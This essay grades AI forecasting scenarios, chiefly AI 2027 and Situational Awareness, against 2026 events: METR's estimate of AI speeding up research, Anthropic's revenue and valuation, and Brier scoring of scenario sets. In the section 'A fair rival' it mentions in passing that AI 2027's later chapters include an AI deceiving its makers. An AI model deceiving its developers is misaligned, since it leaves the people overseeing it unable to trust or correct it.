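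Public attention to AI had the worst result in August, with no rise at all in the survey Kokotajlo's team had chosen to measure it. The team felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. A commenter trusted the survey more than the team's impression, since people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. The team also considered leaving the item out, because AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. It makes sense to count public attention when grading the story's accuracy, but not when estimating when AI will automate research.

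The mid-2026 section of AI 2027 also did badly. In it, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and direct most new chips to one enormous site, but the AI Futures Project team saw no sign of this. The scenario was about right on the technical gap, putting the best Chinese company about six months behind, while an analysis the team cites puts the real gap at about seven.

### Five months ahead

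In November the team's assessment changed sharply. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, on an index that combines many tests. It guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. A simple calculation then gives

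1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7,

which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. They judged that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, a level that the story reaches five months later.

AI's help with research was now ahead of schedule. In the two earlier gradings it had been furthest behind, or close to it, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The new figure describes one company, while the 75 percent pace in August combined several measures, so the scenario as a whole did not go from behind schedule to ahead of it in three months.

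METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times. With different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, its central figure of 1.9 could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed in each case, its contribution would be 1.08 or 2.5 times instead of 1.7. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result unsurprising and consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, though he complained about the missing passages.

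This was unlikely under the team's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, which forecast the fastest progress, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. When the team then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the writers now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

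The team was right to change its mind after such a surprise. But the February date comes from a small part of a model that had just failed, and the team says it couldn't reach firm conclusions about why it failed, so the simpler extrapolations deserve at least as much weight.

### Money at the end of 2026

Revenue is easier to check. In the story, the leading company takes in $35 billion during 2026. By the end of that year, its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) is $55 billion, and investors value it at $2.5 trillion.

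In reality the leader is Anthropic. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by November, and that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

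Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, well below the valuation in the story, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

| Leading company, 2026 | AI 2027 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | $35 billion | About $50 billion or more, if the fourth quarter matches the third |
| Annualised revenue near the end of the year | $55 billion | $81 billion |
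| Valuation | $2.5 trillion | About $1.5 trillion at the share sale in November |

The February grading used OpenAI as the leading company. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, so it would have fallen slightly short. Switching to Anthropic is fair because the story never names a real company. But the change of leader is evidence against the story's assumption that a single company stays ahead throughout.

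### What outside graders found

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in autumn 2025 that the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 had come true about a month late. It described these predictions as the easiest to verify.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) came from forecasters who had contributed to the original timelines study and had expected slower progress than the story's writers did. A year later, they found an "unnerving" number of parallels between the story and real events. In the story, an AI trained to code also becomes good at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The company gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, much as the story's company keeps its best model to itself in January 2027. FutureSearch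 moved its median forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. It also noted that China had done little compared with its large part in the story.

Some of the parallels are loose. In the story, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading company in late 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but in February 2026 the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, a decision that a federal judge later blocked. FutureSearch compares this with a passage in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the fictional company in May 2027. Both episodes involve politics and safety, but a strict grader would mark the story's depiction of the company's relationship with the government wrong, since in the story it begins well. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many of a story's details were right or how close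 they were.

The harshest outside assessment is Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). It uses new data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in the companies' own research. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizons implied by AI 2027 were 111 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those measured at Google. An extrapolation from METR's tests gave a horizon of almost 27 hours for September 2026, while Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

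The 2025 timelines model forecast results on METR's tests, which are tidier than real work, so these figures don't refute it, but they are evidence about how much harder real work is. Eli Lifland had allowed for this difference by requiring a time horizon of ten years (20,000 working hours) on the tests before he would call an AI a superhuman coder. If real horizons stayed a hundred times shorter, that would correspond to 200 hours, or five weeks, of real work. Naam's stronger point is that the gap has been growing. He acknowledges the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Anthropic could help settle the first by publishing comparable data.

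Naam and METR could both be right, because AI that finishes only short tasks on its own could still speed up research a great deal if people divide the work and check the results. Better tests might show how far this is true, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This will also make the story's 2027 chapters harder to grade.

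### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that argued for AGI by 2027. The essay is more an argument with dated forecasts than a story. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the essay's main claims in mid-2026 and found three on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to judge.

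The three predictions on track were that AI would outperform college graduates at much intellectual work by 2025 or 2026, that the computing power and algorithms behind AI would improve at a steady rate, and that investment would soar. It was still unclear whether AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, or whether the American government would start its own AGI project. That grading came before METR's November report, which makes the 2027 prediction look more likely.

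The essay's clear miss was its claim that open-weight models would fade. The scorecard put the best Chinese open-weight models three to six months behind the leaders. The error matters because much of the essay's advice depends on keeping the best models secret. A commenter replied that the open models were too far behind to remove the reasons for an arms race. The grader defended the verdict but admitted that the margin wasn't huge. Unlike most graders, this one had said in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reverse the verdict.

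The essay also described AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate the scorecard cites is $60 billion, from March. By November Anthropic alone was at $81 billion, and adding OpenAI's $50 billion takes the total past $100 billion. Revenue was therefore behind the essay's schedule, but how far behind depends on whether the essay meant one company or several. The grader has to decide that from the essay, not from the result.

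### Why a scenario set can hardly be scored

The British government's 2023 scenarios describe five possible futures for 2030 without assigning them probabilities. "AI Disappoints", the one with the slowest progress, already looks untenable, but that doesn't count against the set because the officials never said it would happen. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, private funding for giant training facilities dries up by early 2026. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a single share sale in November 2026, which rules out this version of Plateau but not the Centre's four other scenarios.

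Probabilities would make a score possible. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the result, counting 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others:

Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a team gives four scenarios probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. If the first one happens, the team's score is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. If the second happens, it is 0.7² + 0.9² + 2 × 0.1² = 1.32. A team that gives every scenario 25 percent scores 0.75 whatever happens, so nobody can judge from the outcome whether that team understood the future.

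Even if the scenarios had probabilities, someone would have to decide which one had happened, and the real 2030 will probably mix several. Without probabilities, a grader can still check whether events stayed within the range the scenarios covered. The British set could fail this test if, for example, events in 2030 depended on something that none of its five futures mentions. But a team can pass easily by making its scenarios extreme enough, so passing is weak evidence of the team's skill.

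### A fair rival

Most grades of AI 2027 come from its own writers. They publish their calculations and have sometimes chosen the less flattering method, but they also choose which predictions to count and when to drop one. An outsider graded the 2021 story but consulted Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Grades from an independent panel that agreed in advance on which claims to count would be more convincing.

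A deeper problem is that the pace score can compare revenue in the story and in reality, but can't assign a speed to an event that happens in only one of them, such as the nationalisation of Chinese AI research. A story could therefore have a pace of 75 percent even if half the events in its plot never happened.

So far, graders can check only the claims that were easiest to predict. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending existing trends, and that 2027 was much less certain because AI would begin to speed up its own development. Accurate predictions for the first two years are therefore mostly evidence that those trends continued, and much weaker evidence for the later events, such as an AI deceiving its makers.

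A scenario's good record means more if it beats a simpler method, such as forecasting one year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 year-ahead forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The 2021 story scored almost the same, 56 percent, on its claims for 2024, three years ahead. This would be remarkable if the two sets of claims were equally hard, but nobody has graded both on one scale.

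Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that asked for point forecasts. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. AI 2027's forecast for the middle of the year was also too optimistic. AI 2027 was more accurate than the survey on revenue, since respondents expected only about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

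Simple trend extrapolation is the strongest competitor to scenarios for forecasting revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so the trend implied $14 billion for the same quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $17 billion. Someone extrapolating in late 2025 would have come closer than AI 2027, which forecast $35 billion for the whole of 2026. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AI 2027's forecast was made at least six months earlier and without knowing which company would lead, but it does show that a good revenue forecast didn't need a scenario.

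By contrast, extending the earlier trend in METR's index would have missed a recent acceleration. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year. AI 2027, however, depicted AI speeding up its own development in 2026. If METR's estimate holds up, it is the best evidence so far that the scenario's reasoning has predictive value beyond extrapolating the trends it started from.
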